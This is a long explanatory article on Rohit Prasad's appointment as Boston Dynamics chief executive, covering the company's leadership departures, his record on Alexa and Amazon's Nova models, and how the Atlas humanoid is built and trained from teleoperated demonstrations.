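# Rohit Prasad's Appointment as Chief Executive of Boston Dynamics and the Plan to Mass-Produce Atlas

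## The appointment and the company Prasad takes over

Boston Dynamics is an American robot maker based in Waltham, Massachusetts. Its most famous machine is Atlas, a humanoid robot. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean parent of the carmakers Hyundai Motor and Kia, controls the company and wants Atlas to work in its car plants. On 6 October 2026, Boston Dynamics announced that Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa and for artificial general intelligence, would become chief executive the next day. The company had not had a permanent chief executive since February.

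INDIA New England News' *Boston Dynamics Appoints Rohit Prasad as Chief Executive Officer* (2026) reproduces much of the company's announcement. Boston Dynamics said the appointment was meant to speed up its "Physical AI" strategy by combining advanced AI with its robotics, and to sell intelligent machines more widely. Jaehoon Chang, who chairs the company's board and is also a vice chair at Hyundai, praised Prasad's "proven ability to turn AI into products at global scale" and also cited Hyundai's strength in manufacturing and logistics. Prasad is also expected to join the board, subject to approval.

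Boston Dynamics credited Prasad with experience of turning physical AI breakthroughs into commercial success, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). That description is generous, since he has spent most of his career on software. Pearl (2026) describes him more exactly in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, saying that his background is primarily in AI, not robotics, though he has long experience with AI software built into a physical product.

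Physical AI is the industry's name for AI that perceives the real world and acts in it through a machine. The company uses the term for systems that perceive, understand and act in real-world environments, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026). A chatbot takes in text and returns text, and a person can ignore a bad answer. A robot beside an assembly line uses camera images and the positions of its own joints to decide how to move, so if it misjudges where a car part is, it can drop it.

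The plan's software depends on foundation models, which are large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Their appeal for robots is largely economic. A conventional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer has programmed, and each new task requires new programming. With a foundation model, engineers hope to add a task by showing examples to a model that already has some general ability to recognise objects and follow instructions. On 5 January 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to combine DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models with Atlas, starting with work in the car industry.

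The body depends on actuators, the motor units that drive a robot's joints. They must be strong enough to lift a load, precise enough to place it, and durable enough to repeat the movement all day. That same month at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, Boston Dynamics announced that Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, will supply the actuators for Atlas. The two companies also committed to building a component supply chain together. A humanoid needs an actuator at nearly every powered joint, so making thousands of robots requires far more actuators than robots.

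### From MIT to a car group

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as an offshoot of the Leg Lab, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that worked on legged machines. Robert Playter, who joined two years later and eventually succeeded Raibert as chief executive, recalled that the company started in a "funky lab in the basement of the MIT Media Lab". For most of the next three decades it built research machines, including a four-legged robot called BigDog and an earlier version of Atlas. That Atlas had hydraulic joints, driven by pressurised fluid, while the present one uses electric motors. Videos of the company's robots jumping and turning backflips made it famous well before it had much to sell.

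Boston Dynamics changed hands three times. Google bought it in 2013. In 2017, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that it would sell the company to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. Hyundai Motor Group took 80 percent in 2021 at a valuation of about $1.1 billion, according to the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) in *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026). SoftBank kept a minority stake, which Hyundai moved to buy in July 2026. That month, Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* that Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, would raise his personal stake in Boston Dynamics to 25 percent.

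According to 虎嗅网, all these sales raise the question of how such advanced robots are supposed to earn money. Under Google, the company was close to a first-rate research laboratory. The push to sell robots began under SoftBank, and Hyundai then narrowed the goal to getting them into real production lines. In a message printed in Wessling (2026), *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*, Raibert recalls handing over to Playter when the time came to steer a pure research operation towards commerce. Playter took the job in the autumn of 2019 and later described his task as turning an innovation lab into "a sustainable, scalable business". The brief Prasad received in October 2026 is therefore the one his predecessor took on seven years earlier.

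The company now offers three robots. Atlas, a humanoid meant for industrial work, has joints that rotate fully, so it can move in ways a person cannot. Spot is a four-legged robot that customers use to inspect industrial sites. Stretch handles boxes in warehouses.

Spot, Stretch and Atlas have very unequal commercial records. Spot went on sale in 2020, and two years later the crew decommissioning the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan began using it to survey the site, Wessling reports. Stretch followed in 2022. The logistics company DHL has since committed to more than 1,000 additional units, according to *Our robotic future*, a profile reproduced by Boston Dynamics, but that figure does not show how many are running. Boston Dynamics first showed the product version of Atlas in January 2026. All of that year's units were to go to Hyundai's robot training centre in Georgia and to Google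 DeepMind, which both have ties to Boston Dynamics, with further customers planned for 2027.

Hyundai owns most of Boston Dynamics, and its car plants are the largest intended customer for Atlas. Its parts maker supplies the actuators, and its logistics company, Hyundai Glovis, brings supply-chain experience. A young product benefits from a patient first buyer that can offer factories and production data. But orders from a parent company are weak evidence of demand, and according to 虎嗅网, it is still unclear whether customers outside the group will keep paying.

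### How the post fell vacant

Playter, who had been with the company for more than thirty years, told staff by email on 10 February 2026 that he was stepping down and that his last day would be 27 February. The board had no successor ready, so Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while the directors began a search. Only five weeks earlier, Playter had stood beside Chang at Hyundai's CES presentation, in a photograph that Hyundai Motor Group released with its new robotics strategy. In the Korean press, 김 (2026) called the resignation a surprise move in *Boston Dynamics CEO Replacement and Hyundai Motor Group Chairman Chung Eui-sun's Strategy*.

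McMaster served as interim chief executive for a little over seven months. During that time, in June 2026, McMaster appeared with state and city officials when Boston Dynamics announced a new 323,000-square-foot facility in Waltham. But the company also had to move Atlas from prototype to product in those months, without a permanent chief executive and with much of its senior team gone.

Aaron Saunders, the chief technology officer, was the first to leave. He had spent 22 years at the company and was an early developer of BigDog. He became vice president in charge of engineering teams in 2018 and chief technology officer in 2021, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind taps Boston Dynamics' former CTO*. By September 2025 he had announced on LinkedIn that he was giving up the role, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics see leadership changes*. On 21 November, Semafor's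 *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had hired him. The Independent reported that his new post was vice president of hardware engineering.

Scott Kuindersma, the vice president for robotics research, left on the same day as Playter. Starnews (2026) reported on 19 February that his last day would be 27 February, and that he had joined in 2018 and designed much of the software behind Atlas's dancing and gymnastics. Komo's *Who are Boston Dynamics's decision-makers?*, a compiled company profile of uncertain reliability, instead lists him as leaving in January and expected to join Google DeepMind in June. The contemporary Korean report is more trustworthy on the date. The profile is weaker evidence for his destination, so his move to DeepMind is less certain than Saunders's.

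The chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer left after Playter and before 1 May 2026 (Jones 2026, *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*). Jones gives only their job titles, but they were very probably Selma Svendsen and Marc Theermann, both of whom Komo lists as having left in early 2026. Svendsen had been chief operating officer since April 2024 and had earlier spent more than fifteen years at iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners (The Org, *Selma Svendsen*). Theermann joined from Google in March 2021 to run the commercialisation strategy and oversee product, marketing and business development (Boston Dynamics 2021). Jones also reports that other robotics researchers and senior engineers left, but does not name them.

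Google DeepMind's role is awkward for Boston Dynamics. DeepMind is its AI partner and one of the first recipients of Atlas, but it also belongs to the group that once owned the company, and it now employs Saunders, the engineer who oversaw all of the company's technical development. DeepMind wants to make Gemini a universal control platform for robots, which The Decoder compares to Android, the system that runs on phones from many manufacturers. If DeepMind succeeds, the software that Boston Dynamics is counting on for Atlas could also become available to its rivals, informed by Saunders's knowledge of robot hardware.

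Zachary Jackowski, who was a vice president and general manager in January, has since filled part of the gap. He is now chief product and technology officer, according to the heading of Hyundai Motor Group's *Zachary Jackowski, Chief Product and Technology Officer of Boston Dynamics*. The role covers Saunders's old field and part of what Theermann used to run. Jackowski's knowledge of the machines matters a good deal because Prasad comes from outside robotics.

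### Retirement or removal

The reason so many people left within a year is disputed. The company announced that Playter planned to retire and thanked him warmly for turning a small research laboratory into a successful business. In his email, Playter described leaving as his own "incredibly difficult decision" and did not use the word "retirement". He wrote that a new chief executive would bring "the experience and energy required for this next phase" and described the remaining leadership team as strong, capable and united.

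Former employees told Jones a different version, in which the board pushed the executives out because it was unhappy with the company's narrowing lead over competitors. They also described pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai sooner. By their count the company was making roughly four Atlas robots a month, while Hyundai was talking of putting tens of thousands in its plants within a few years.

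A company spokesperson answered that the changes were "designed to help us prepare for the next chapter", when Boston Dynamics would need a structure that could support mass manufacturing and rapid growth. The spokesperson added that the company was switching from the prototype to the production version of Atlas and quickly raising its capacity.

The former employees' account has some circumstantial support. A board that has planned a founder-era chief executive's retirement usually has a successor to present, but this one had to begin a search. The leadership team that Playter's email called united lost its operating and strategy chiefs in less than three months. The spokesperson also supported the account, perhaps unintentionally, by describing the changes as designed, which implies that someone planned them and that they were not unrelated personal decisions. The statement gives a respectable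 reason for a reorganisation but does not contradict the claim that the board forced people out. The spokesperson may, however, have been referring to the new structure and not the departures that made room for it.

There are also good reasons for caution. The former employees are anonymous, and they may not be the fairest judges of a company that they or their colleagues have left. It is also unclear how close any of them were to the board's discussions. One cause may not explain every departure, either. Saunders gave up his role months before Playter did and took a senior job elsewhere. Jones writes that Saunders "defected", which suggests that he chose to leave rather than being dismissed by the board. Starnews likewise describes Kuindersma's exit as a resignation, part of a drain of staff that began with the technology chief. Some of these people may have left because the board wanted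 them gone, and others because a rich laboratory with a growing interest in robots made them an offer.

Investors saw the change of chief executive as a turn towards sales. Hyundai Motor's shares rose 5.9 percent in Seoul on 11 February, the day after Playter's announcement. *CEO of Boston Dynamics to step down* (Kim and Lee, 2026) quotes James Hong, an analyst at the investment bank Macquarie, who thought the resignation was the likely cause and called Playter's team "R&D-oriented". This is evidence of what the market hoped for, but not of what the directors had said to Playter. Hong's description is also harsh, since Playter had taken the job to lead the company out of pure research and had brought Spot and Stretch to market.

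In both versions, Hyundai wants many more robots, and Boston Dynamics under Playter was not yet set up to make them. They differ on whether the company was also losing its technical advantage. The choice of successor is suggestive but doesn't settle the question. If output had been its only worry, the board could have looked for someone who had run factories. Instead the board, led by a Hyundai vice chair, chose an executive who had run AI teams, and Chang's statement left the manufacturing to Hyundai. The directors may have thought that rivals were catching up and that the next advantage would come from software. They may just as easily have seen no need to hire a manufacturer when a car group already owned the company. In either case, the board was relying on Prasad's record with Alexa and Amazon's own AI models.

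## Rohit Prasad's record at Amazon: Alexa and Nova

Prasad has spent most of his career getting computers to understand speech. He grew up in Ranchi, in eastern India, earned an engineering degree at the Birla Institute of Technology, Mesra, and then went to the United States for graduate work in electrical engineering and computer science. *The Pioneer* traces his interest in speech partly to *Star Trek*, whose characters talk with the ship's computer.

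Prasad worked for nearly 14 years at BBN Technologies, a research contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that the defence company Raytheon bought in 2009. According to INDIA New England News, he led machine-learning research there and its application for the American government and commercial customers. Much of BBN's government work in those years concerned speech, including systems that transcribed and translated foreign broadcasts. Newsway's *보스턴다이나믹스 새 수장에 '알렉사' 주역 프라사드* (2026), a South Korean report that follows Hyundai's account of his career, treats this period as evidence that he can turn laboratory technology into a business. That is a little strong, because a government transcription system has few users, most of them trained, and does not have to be sold to consumers.

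Amazon hired Prasad in 2013, when it was developing a speaker that people could talk to. The company released it in November 2014 as the Echo, with Alexa as its software. Prasad stayed for 12 years and rose to senior vice president. He remained based in the Boston area, though Amazon's headquarters were in Seattle.

### How the original Alexa worked

A request to the original Alexa passed through four steps. The first was wake-word detection. The Echo held a few seconds of sound in its memory and ran a small program that checked it for the word "Alexa". The program ran on the device because streaming every sound in a home to a data centre would have been expensive and would have alarmed the people living there. The Echo started sending audio to Amazon's servers only when the program's score passed a threshold. If engineers set the threshold too low, a television advertisement could wake the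 device, and if they set it too high, the device failed to respond to its owner.

Speech recognition then turned the audio into text. A classical recogniser searches for the sequence of words W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W), where A is the recorded sound. The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how likely anyone is to say them. The second factor helps the recogniser choose "play some jazz" over nonsense that sounds much the same. Recognition was harder for the Echo than for a phone because the person talking might be across the room while the device itself was playing music. The first Echo had seven microphones, which let the software favour sound from one direction.

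Software on the servers then worked out what the person wanted by matching the text to one of a fixed list of intents and picking out the details that intent required. "Set a timer for ten minutes" became the intent to set a timer, with a duration of ten minutes. Finally, an ordinary program carried out the request and a speech synthesiser read out a reply.

This design was fast and predictable, but somebody had to define every intent in advance. Amazon's engineers defined those for timers, music and lights. Outside developers defined others for add-ons called skills, which is how Alexa grew into the ecosystem of products, services and partners that Newsway mentions. Requests that nobody had foreseen usually failed, a weakness that conventional industrial robots largely share.

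### Hundreds of millions of users, and large losses

Alexa's reach is the best evidence Prasad's supporters have, although the figures measure different things. In a message to staff in December 2025, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the service "touches hundreds of millions of customers' lives every day". In February 2025, Amazon had reported more than 600 million Alexa devices. The Pioneer writes of hundreds of millions of households, which is probably too many, or at least doesn't follow from the number of devices, since many homes have more than one Echo. Even on a cautious reading, very few people in AI have worked on a product that so many people use at home.

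Alexa did not make money in proportion to its popularity. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, from internal documents, that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Business Insider had reported in November 2022 that the division that included Alexa was on course to lose about $10 billion that year. Both figures also cover other hardware, such as Kindle readers. Amazon sold the Echo cheaply, like its other devices, and hoped to earn the money back when people used it to shop or subscribe, but most of them used it for timers, music and the weather.

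Prasad was the head scientist, and other executives ran the devices business and set its prices, so it would be unfair to blame him for the losses or give him all the credit for 600 million devices, which sold partly because they were cheap. He reached the global scale that Chang praised while leading the technical side of a much larger organisation. At Boston Dynamics he will be responsible for the commercial side as well. Newsway's *현대차 로봇사업 '수익화' 시동 첫 단추* (2026) describes his task as commercialising humanoid robots and making them profitable, and his years with Alexa offer little evidence of whether he can make them profitable.

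### Putting a language model behind Alexa

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It let anyone type a loosely worded question and get a fluent answer, which made Alexa's list of intents look old. Pearl summarises a 2024 Wall Street Journal profile in which Prasad, dazzled by ChatGPT, led a team of thousands in trying to catch up. In the middle of 2023, Amazon made him head scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term normally means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, but at Amazon it was also the name of a department. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025) reports that former Alexa executives filled nearly all of the department's senior posts at the start. The department ran both Amazon's new models and what Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025) calls the "digital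 brains" of Alexa.

The new version, Alexa+, keeps the wake word and still has to turn speech into an action, but a large language model replaces the fixed list of intents. The model reads the request together with the earlier conversation and a description of the tools it may use, such as a program that dims the lights or one that books a restaurant table. It then writes out which tool to call and with what details. Other software makes the call and returns the result to the model, which either calls another tool or writes a reply. If someone says that the room is too dark and that guests are coming at seven, the request matches no intent on the old list, but the model can work out that the person wants the lights on and perhaps offer a reminder for half past six.

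Amazon gave up some predictability in exchange. The old system mapped the same sentence to the same intent almost every time. A language model generates its output from probabilities, so it can call the wrong tool, pass a wrong number to the right one, or confidently give a false answer. It is also much larger, so replies take longer. People are less forgiving of a kitchen timer that never rings than of a chatbot's odd remark about history. In January 2025 Prasad told the Financial Times that made-up answers would have to fall close to zero, which he described as an open problem for the whole industry.

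These difficulties badly delayed the product. Amazon demonstrated an Alexa with a language model in September 2023 but did not announce Alexa+ until February 2025, 17 months later. Goldman recalls two earlier Fortune reports. In the first, from June 2024, more than a dozen employees who had worked on Alexa described how Amazon had wasted its lead, partly because it lacked adequate data, while Prasad pressed the team to work harder and to "get some magic" out of the model. The second, about six months later, cited leaked company documents that identified critical flaws in the new version. Employees of a troubled project are not neutral witnesses, but the documents and the 17-month gap are harder to dismiss.

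The complaint about data is surprising, because Amazon had been recording requests to Alexa for a decade. The requests were probably the wrong kind of data. Most people speak to an Echo in short commands, and a model learns very little about holding a conversation from millions of requests for the weather. Even a large amount of data from a product is useful for a new task only if it resembles that task, and this is even more true of robots.

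Amazon opened Alexa+ to all its American customers in February 2026. It costs $19.99 a month by itself but comes free with Prime, the company's shopping subscription, so even a large number of users would not show that people will pay for it. Alexa+ runs partly on models that Prasad's group built, but Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, answers some of its queries, according to Goldman. This could count against Prasad, since his department existed largely to give Amazon a strong model of its own, but using Claude may also have been the sensible decision for the product. Boston Dynamics has made a similar choice in bringing Google DeepMind's models to Atlas, and a chief executive who insisted on building everything in-house would be a poor match for that plan.

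### The Nova models and his departure

Nova is the family of foundation models that Prasad's department built. Amazon released the first ones in December 2024 at re:Invent, the annual conference of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). They ranged from a small text-only model to a larger one that also accepted images and video, and separate models generated images and video. Amazon intended Nova mostly for companies that already rented computing from AWS and wanted to build AI into their own software. These companies could use Nova through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers.

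Amazon competed largely on price. It said at launch that its Nova models cost at least 75 percent less than the best-performing models in the same class on Bedrock. The comparison was convenient for Amazon, because Bedrock did not then offer the leading models from OpenAI or Google. Still, price matters a great deal to a firm that uses a model to process millions of invoices or customer emails, and many such jobs do not need the most capable model.

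GeekWire described the Nova models in December 2025 as competitive on industry benchmarks, but added that most observers saw Amazon as a fast follower, behind OpenAI, Google and others. Jassy said Prasad's group had built twelve models in two years and that tens of thousands of companies were using them, though that number may include companies that only tried a model once. In October 2025, Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, put AWS in "last place" among cloud companies in AI, but he was judging the whole cloud business, and Prasad ran only part of it. Nova had still not caught up by late 2026, when the strongest publicly available models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

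Amazon released the second generation, Nova 2, at the start of December 2025, along with Nova Forge, a service that lets businesses customise the models with their own data. In an interview with GeekWire at the launch, Prasad called Forge "a game changer". He also took an unusually modest view of AGI, a term that was in his job title. He objected to Silicon Valley's habit of treating it as "some kind of a god power", and spoke of "generally intelligent systems that you can specialize for your purpose". Hyundai needs something similar, a robot with enough general ability that a plant can adapt it to its own parts and racks without starting again.

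Two weeks later, on 17 December 2025, Jassy told staff that Prasad "has decided to leave Amazon at the end of this year". Peter DeSantis, who had spent 27 years at Amazon and most recently ran much of its cloud infrastructure, took charge of a new organisation that combined the AGI department with chip design and quantum computing. Jassy announced the departure near the end of a memo that was mainly about DeSantis, though he thanked Prasad and called him "missionary, passionate, and selfless".

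Goldman found the departure somewhat surprising because Prasad had so recently been presenting the new models, and GeekWire noted that he had given no hint of it. The memo describes the decision as his own but does not make clear whether he decided to leave before or after learning that Jassy would put the department under somebody else. The timing affects how much can be inferred from his departure. Jassy said he made the change because of the benefits of developing models, chips and cloud software together. This is a plausible reason for choosing an infrastructure specialist and need not imply that Prasad had failed, although companies seldom reorganise a department they think is ahead of its competitors.

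The memo also put Pieter Abbeel in charge of the team that builds Amazon's base models. Abbeel is a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded Covariant, a start-up whose AI models helped robots adapt quickly to new surroundings and tasks. Amazon had hired him and his co-founders in 2024 and licensed their software. Less than ten months after the memo, Boston Dynamics gave its top job to Prasad, a speech scientist, though somebody with Abbeel's background would have been the more obvious choice on paper.

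### An AI specialist in charge of a robot maker

The case for Prasad begins with the difficulty of adapting a robot to each new task. 虎嗅网 asks what happens when a humanoid that has learned to move one part meets a part of another size, a different rack or a different factory. If engineers have to develop and tune the system again each time, selling humanoids remains a project business that depends on a lot of skilled labour, and building thousands of robots only multiplies the work. Boston Dynamics says that once one Atlas has learned a skill, the company can quickly pass it to all the others. Alexa's engineers had a similar advantage, since an improvement on Amazon's servers reached every Echo at once. 虎嗅网 considers Prasad's experience of connecting a technical organisation, its models and the needs of a product the most valuable part of his career.

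The Pioneer similarly argues that Boston Dynamics, after decades of work on hardware and control, now needs machines that can understand changing surroundings and learn tasks, and that Prasad's background "could help bridge that gap". Pearl expects him to repeat some version of the catching up he did at Amazon after ChatGPT. That comparison is less flattering than it first seems, because Amazon took more than two years to catch up far enough to have a respectable family of models and a working Alexa+, and it did not overtake any competitor.

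These are all journalists' assessments, based on his career before he had done anything in the new post. Comparing the two jobs is a harder test.

Voice assistants and humanoid robots differ most in the consequences of their mistakes. A wrong answer from Alexa is usually just a bad experience, as 虎嗅网 puts it, while a heavy humanoid that fails on a production line can stop the line, damage equipment or cause an accident. A factory robot also has more chances to fail. If a voice assistant handles 99 percent of requests correctly, a household that makes ten requests a day will see one failure every ten days on average. A robot that places one part a minute makes 480 placements in an eight-hour shift, so at the same success rate it fails about five times per shift. At 99.9 percent it still fails roughly once every two shifts. Whether a factory can tolerate that depends on the kind of failure,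 since a robot that notices its hand is empty and tries again loses a few seconds, while one that drops a part into the machinery causes much more disruption.

Prasad has some experience of this problem. Alexa+ was long delayed largely because his team struggled to make a probabilistic model dependable enough to operate devices in people's homes, and his remark about bringing false answers close to zero shows that he took the problem seriously. One could argue that shipping late was the right choice, and that a factory manager should prefer it to shipping too early. A less kind reading is that he has already faced an easier version of the central problem in his new job, and that his team took far longer than planned to deal with it.

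The other large difference is data. Every request to Alexa produced a recording, and when people rephrased a request, they gave Amazon a hint that the first attempt had gone wrong. Customers supplied this data free by using a product they had bought. Robot makers have no comparable source, so someone has to produce most of the examples, for instance by steering a robot through the task. A company can't collect data from a fleet it hasn't built, and it will struggle to sell the fleet until the robots have learned enough to be useful. Amazon got around the equivalent problem by selling a cheap loudspeaker that was worth having for music alone, but an Atlas that can't yet do a job has no such secondary use.

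Hyundai can break part of this circle by putting robots into its own plants before they are profitable. A factory also has less variety than a home. Alexa had to deal with every accent, every kitchen and any subject a user raised. A robot at a fixed station handles a limited set of parts, under the same lights, in an order the plant knows in advance. The robot has to be much more reliable than Alexa, but because it faces less variety, a narrow and well-chosen first task may need less data than the general problem suggests.

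The hardware also differs. An Echo has almost no moving parts, and if one breaks, the owner can throw it away and buy another. According to 虎嗅网, Boston Dynamics must solve mechanical reliability, safety validation, maintenance, the supply chain and cost, in addition to the model. Customers will ask how long a robot takes to install, how many tasks it completes in an hour, how often a person has to take over, and how quickly it recovers from a fault. Better AI helps with some of these, particularly installation time and human takeovers, but it can't stop a joint from wearing out.

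Playter would have known these problems first-hand because, as Wessling notes, he was chief operating officer before he became chief executive. A newcomer to robotics could normally rely on experienced colleagues, but many of the company's most experienced people have left. Prasad will therefore depend heavily on Jackowski, the product and technology chief, and on Hyundai's manufacturing staff. This dependence seems a bigger risk than his lack of a robotics background, because chief executives often manage work they couldn't do themselves, provided somebody close to them can tell them when a plan is unrealistic.

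虎嗅网 suggests judging the appointment by three results: whether Atlas runs steadily on a production site, whether Boston Dynamics can copy a skill to more workstations with less data and tuning, and whether a large customer outside Hyundai keeps paying for the robots. Prasad's record is most encouraging on copying skills, which is mainly a problem of models and software. It is least helpful on keeping an outside customer, because Alexa gained its hundreds of millions of users while Amazon was willing to lose billions of dollars on the devices. Hyundai is in much the same position with Atlas for now.

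## The Atlas robot and how it learns its tasks

According to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), Atlas is 1.9 metres tall, weighs 90 kilograms and has a reach of 2.3 metres. It is somewhat taller than most of the people it would work beside, but it can still use the racks, aisles and workbenches that a factory already has. This is the main practical argument for a humanoid. A fixed robot arm is often faster at a single job, but the factory has to arrange the job around it.

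Atlas can lift 30 kilograms (66 pounds) on a sustained basis, or 20 kilograms with one hand. It can lift 50 kilograms (110 pounds) only for a moment, though news reports usually give that figure as its strength. A robot that moves parts all day has to stay within the sustained limit, which is still above the 23 kilograms that NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety, recommends as the maximum for a person under ideal conditions. The recommended maximum is lower if the worker has to twist or reach.

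Atlas's battery lasts four hours in ordinary use and two hours with heavy lifting. When it runs low, the robot walks to a charging station and changes the battery without help, which takes about three minutes. A spent battery recharges in an hour and a half, so one spare should be enough to keep a robot working around the clock. Even with heavy lifting, the robot would lose only about 2.5 percent of its time to battery changes, plus the walk to the station.

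Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, such as bending one joint. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* describes it turning its arms, head and torso through 360 degrees and getting up from the floor using only its feet. Because its torso can turn, Atlas can stand between a rack and a cart and rotate at the waist instead of stepping around, which saves floor space and a little time on each part it moves.

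The rotating joints also make the robot easier to maintain. *Training a humanoid robot for hard work* (Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi) explains that Boston Dynamics made unlimited rotation possible by removing every cable that crossed a joint, and that these cables were the main cause of hardware failures in the actuators. The body has only two types of actuator, two identical arms and two identical legs, so a factory can keep fewer spare parts. A technician can replace an arm, leg, hand or head within a few minutes.

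Most of the other specifications concern working in a factory. Atlas is sealed against dust and water and works at temperatures from -20 to 40 degrees Celsius. It can read barcodes and radio tags, and a program called Orbit connects it to the software that a factory uses to track production and stock. Atlas needs that connection because the part it should fetch often depends on which car is coming down the line.

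Atlas also detects people and has what Boston Dynamics calls fenceless guarding, in which sensors replace the cage around a conventional industrial robot. This is harder to do safely with a humanoid. A fixed arm can usually stop when someone comes too close, but a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors may fall over.

### The four-fingered hand

Until autumn 2026, Atlas mostly worked with a three-fingered gripper. It had seven actuators, touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palm, according to Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*. The gripper could recognise when it had dropped something and was strong enough to hold up the whole robot in a handstand. Boston Dynamics says in *Ask a roboticist* that it didn't simply copy the human hand because Atlas's hand has to handle heavy objects and survive being hit on a table when the robot makes a mistake.

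Boston Dynamics showed a new hand on 1 October 2026. It has three fingers with three degrees of freedom each and a thumb with four, for a total of 13. *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고* (파이낸셜뉴스 [Financial News], 2026) describes a video in which Atlas fits a bit into an electric drill, grips the handle, presses the button and drills a hole in a piece of wood. The robot also turns a small nut onto a bolt with its fingertips, spins a drumstick and rolls two golf balls in one hand.

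The extra joints mainly help Atlas move an object inside its hand. A robot with a simple gripper that picks up a part the wrong way round has to put it down and try again, or pass it to the other hand. With the new hand, Atlas can turn the part in its fingers and catch a part that starts to slip. The hand is only slightly larger than a person's, so Atlas can use ordinary tools.

Фокин (2026), in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*, reports that the engineers left out Atlas's little finger after fastening their own little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and noting what they could no longer do. They decided that a fifth digit wasn't worth three more actuators per hand, or six per robot and 180,000 a year at Hyundai's planned production rate. The actuators sit in the finger joints as replaceable modules, which should make the hand easier to repair.

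*How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview in which Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Atlas, called hands "a ruthless design trade-off". He said that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. He has an obvious interest in that view, but it fits his team's design choices. Boston Dynamics says the hand can withstand the repeated knocks of industrial work, but only long use in a factory can test that.

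### Learning from demonstrations

Atlas has so many joints that it is very hard to program by hand, so Boston Dynamics trains much of its behaviour. Sometimes people show the robot what to do, and sometimes a program practises in simulation. According to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas evolution from research robot to industrial humanoid*, the company used both methods in 2025 to prepare Atlas for parts sequencing, which means putting car parts in the order the assembly line will need them.

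Boston Dynamics uses the demonstrations to train a large behavior model, a foundation model that turns camera images, readings from the robot's body and an instruction into robot movements. It developed the model with the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the research arm of a Hyundai competitor. *Large behavior models Atlas find new footing*, a Boston Dynamics account from August 2025, describes the process.

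First, an operator performs the task by steering the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset showing the view from the cameras in Atlas's head, holds a controller in each hand, and wears trackers on the chest and feet. If the operator's hand moves one centimetre, so does the robot's. An early version had no foot trackers, so Atlas could crouch and reach but couldn't take a step, which ruled out many useful tasks.

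A separate control program keeps the robot upright throughout. It uses model predictive control, which means it repeatedly calculates how the body will move over the next moments and chooses motor commands that let the robot follow the operator's input without losing its balance or hitting its own limbs. The trained network later sends its commands through the same interface as the operator, so it doesn't have to learn balance from scratch and its training can focus on where the hands and feet should go.

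Staff then review the recordings, discard poor ones and label the rest. The engineers train one network on all the tasks together and test it on a standard set of tasks. They use the results to decide what to record next. In early tests, for example, the robot couldn't cope when a part fell on the floor or the lid of a bin closed. The team recorded operators recovering from these accidents and retrained the network, without changing the algorithm.

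The network has 450 million adjustable numbers, which is small compared with chatbots. It receives images from the head cameras 30 times a second, along with the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. It outputs a sequence of 48 actions, or 1.6 seconds of movement. Atlas normally carries out the first 24, and then the network uses new input to produce another sequence. If something unexpected happens just after a sequence begins, the network may not respond for most of a second, though the balance program reacts faster.

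The network produces each run by starting with random numbers and gradually cleaning them up. For the similar model that TRI built for its own robots, the TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, gives the rule for each step:

A(k−1) = α × [A(k) − γ × ε(O, A(k), k)]

Here A(k) is the planned movement with k steps of cleaning left, and O is what the robot observes, including the instruction. The network calculates ε, its estimate of the noise still in the plan. The constants γ and α control how much noise each step removes and how the result is scaled. After the last step, A(0) is a movement the robot can carry out. Atlas's network uses a closely related method called flow matching, in which it learns which direction to move the random numbers to turn them into a plausible movement.

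Starting from random numbers helps because people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators reach around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict the average movement would steer the arm straight into the obstacle, while a network that starts from random numbers can produce a movement that passes on one side or the other.

### The Toyota experiment

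The commercial case for large behavior models depends on whether a robot that has learned many tasks needs fewer examples to learn the next one. The most careful test of this idea, in the TRI team's paper, used robot arms at fixed stations, not humanoids.

The team trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which combined TRI's own recordings of more than 500 tasks with public datasets. The team then fine-tuned a model, giving it extra training on a single task, and compared it with a model of the same design trained only on that task.

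The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots, normally 50 for each model on each task under each set of conditions, and many more in simulation. The person running the robot didn't know which model was in control. The team randomised the order of the models and used a camera overlay to put the objects back in the same places each time. A second group of people rechecked about 27 percent of the real-world results and disagreed about success in only 2.3 percent of those. Without these precautions, an evaluator who hoped the new model would win could easily favour it, for example by placing a cup in a more convenient position.

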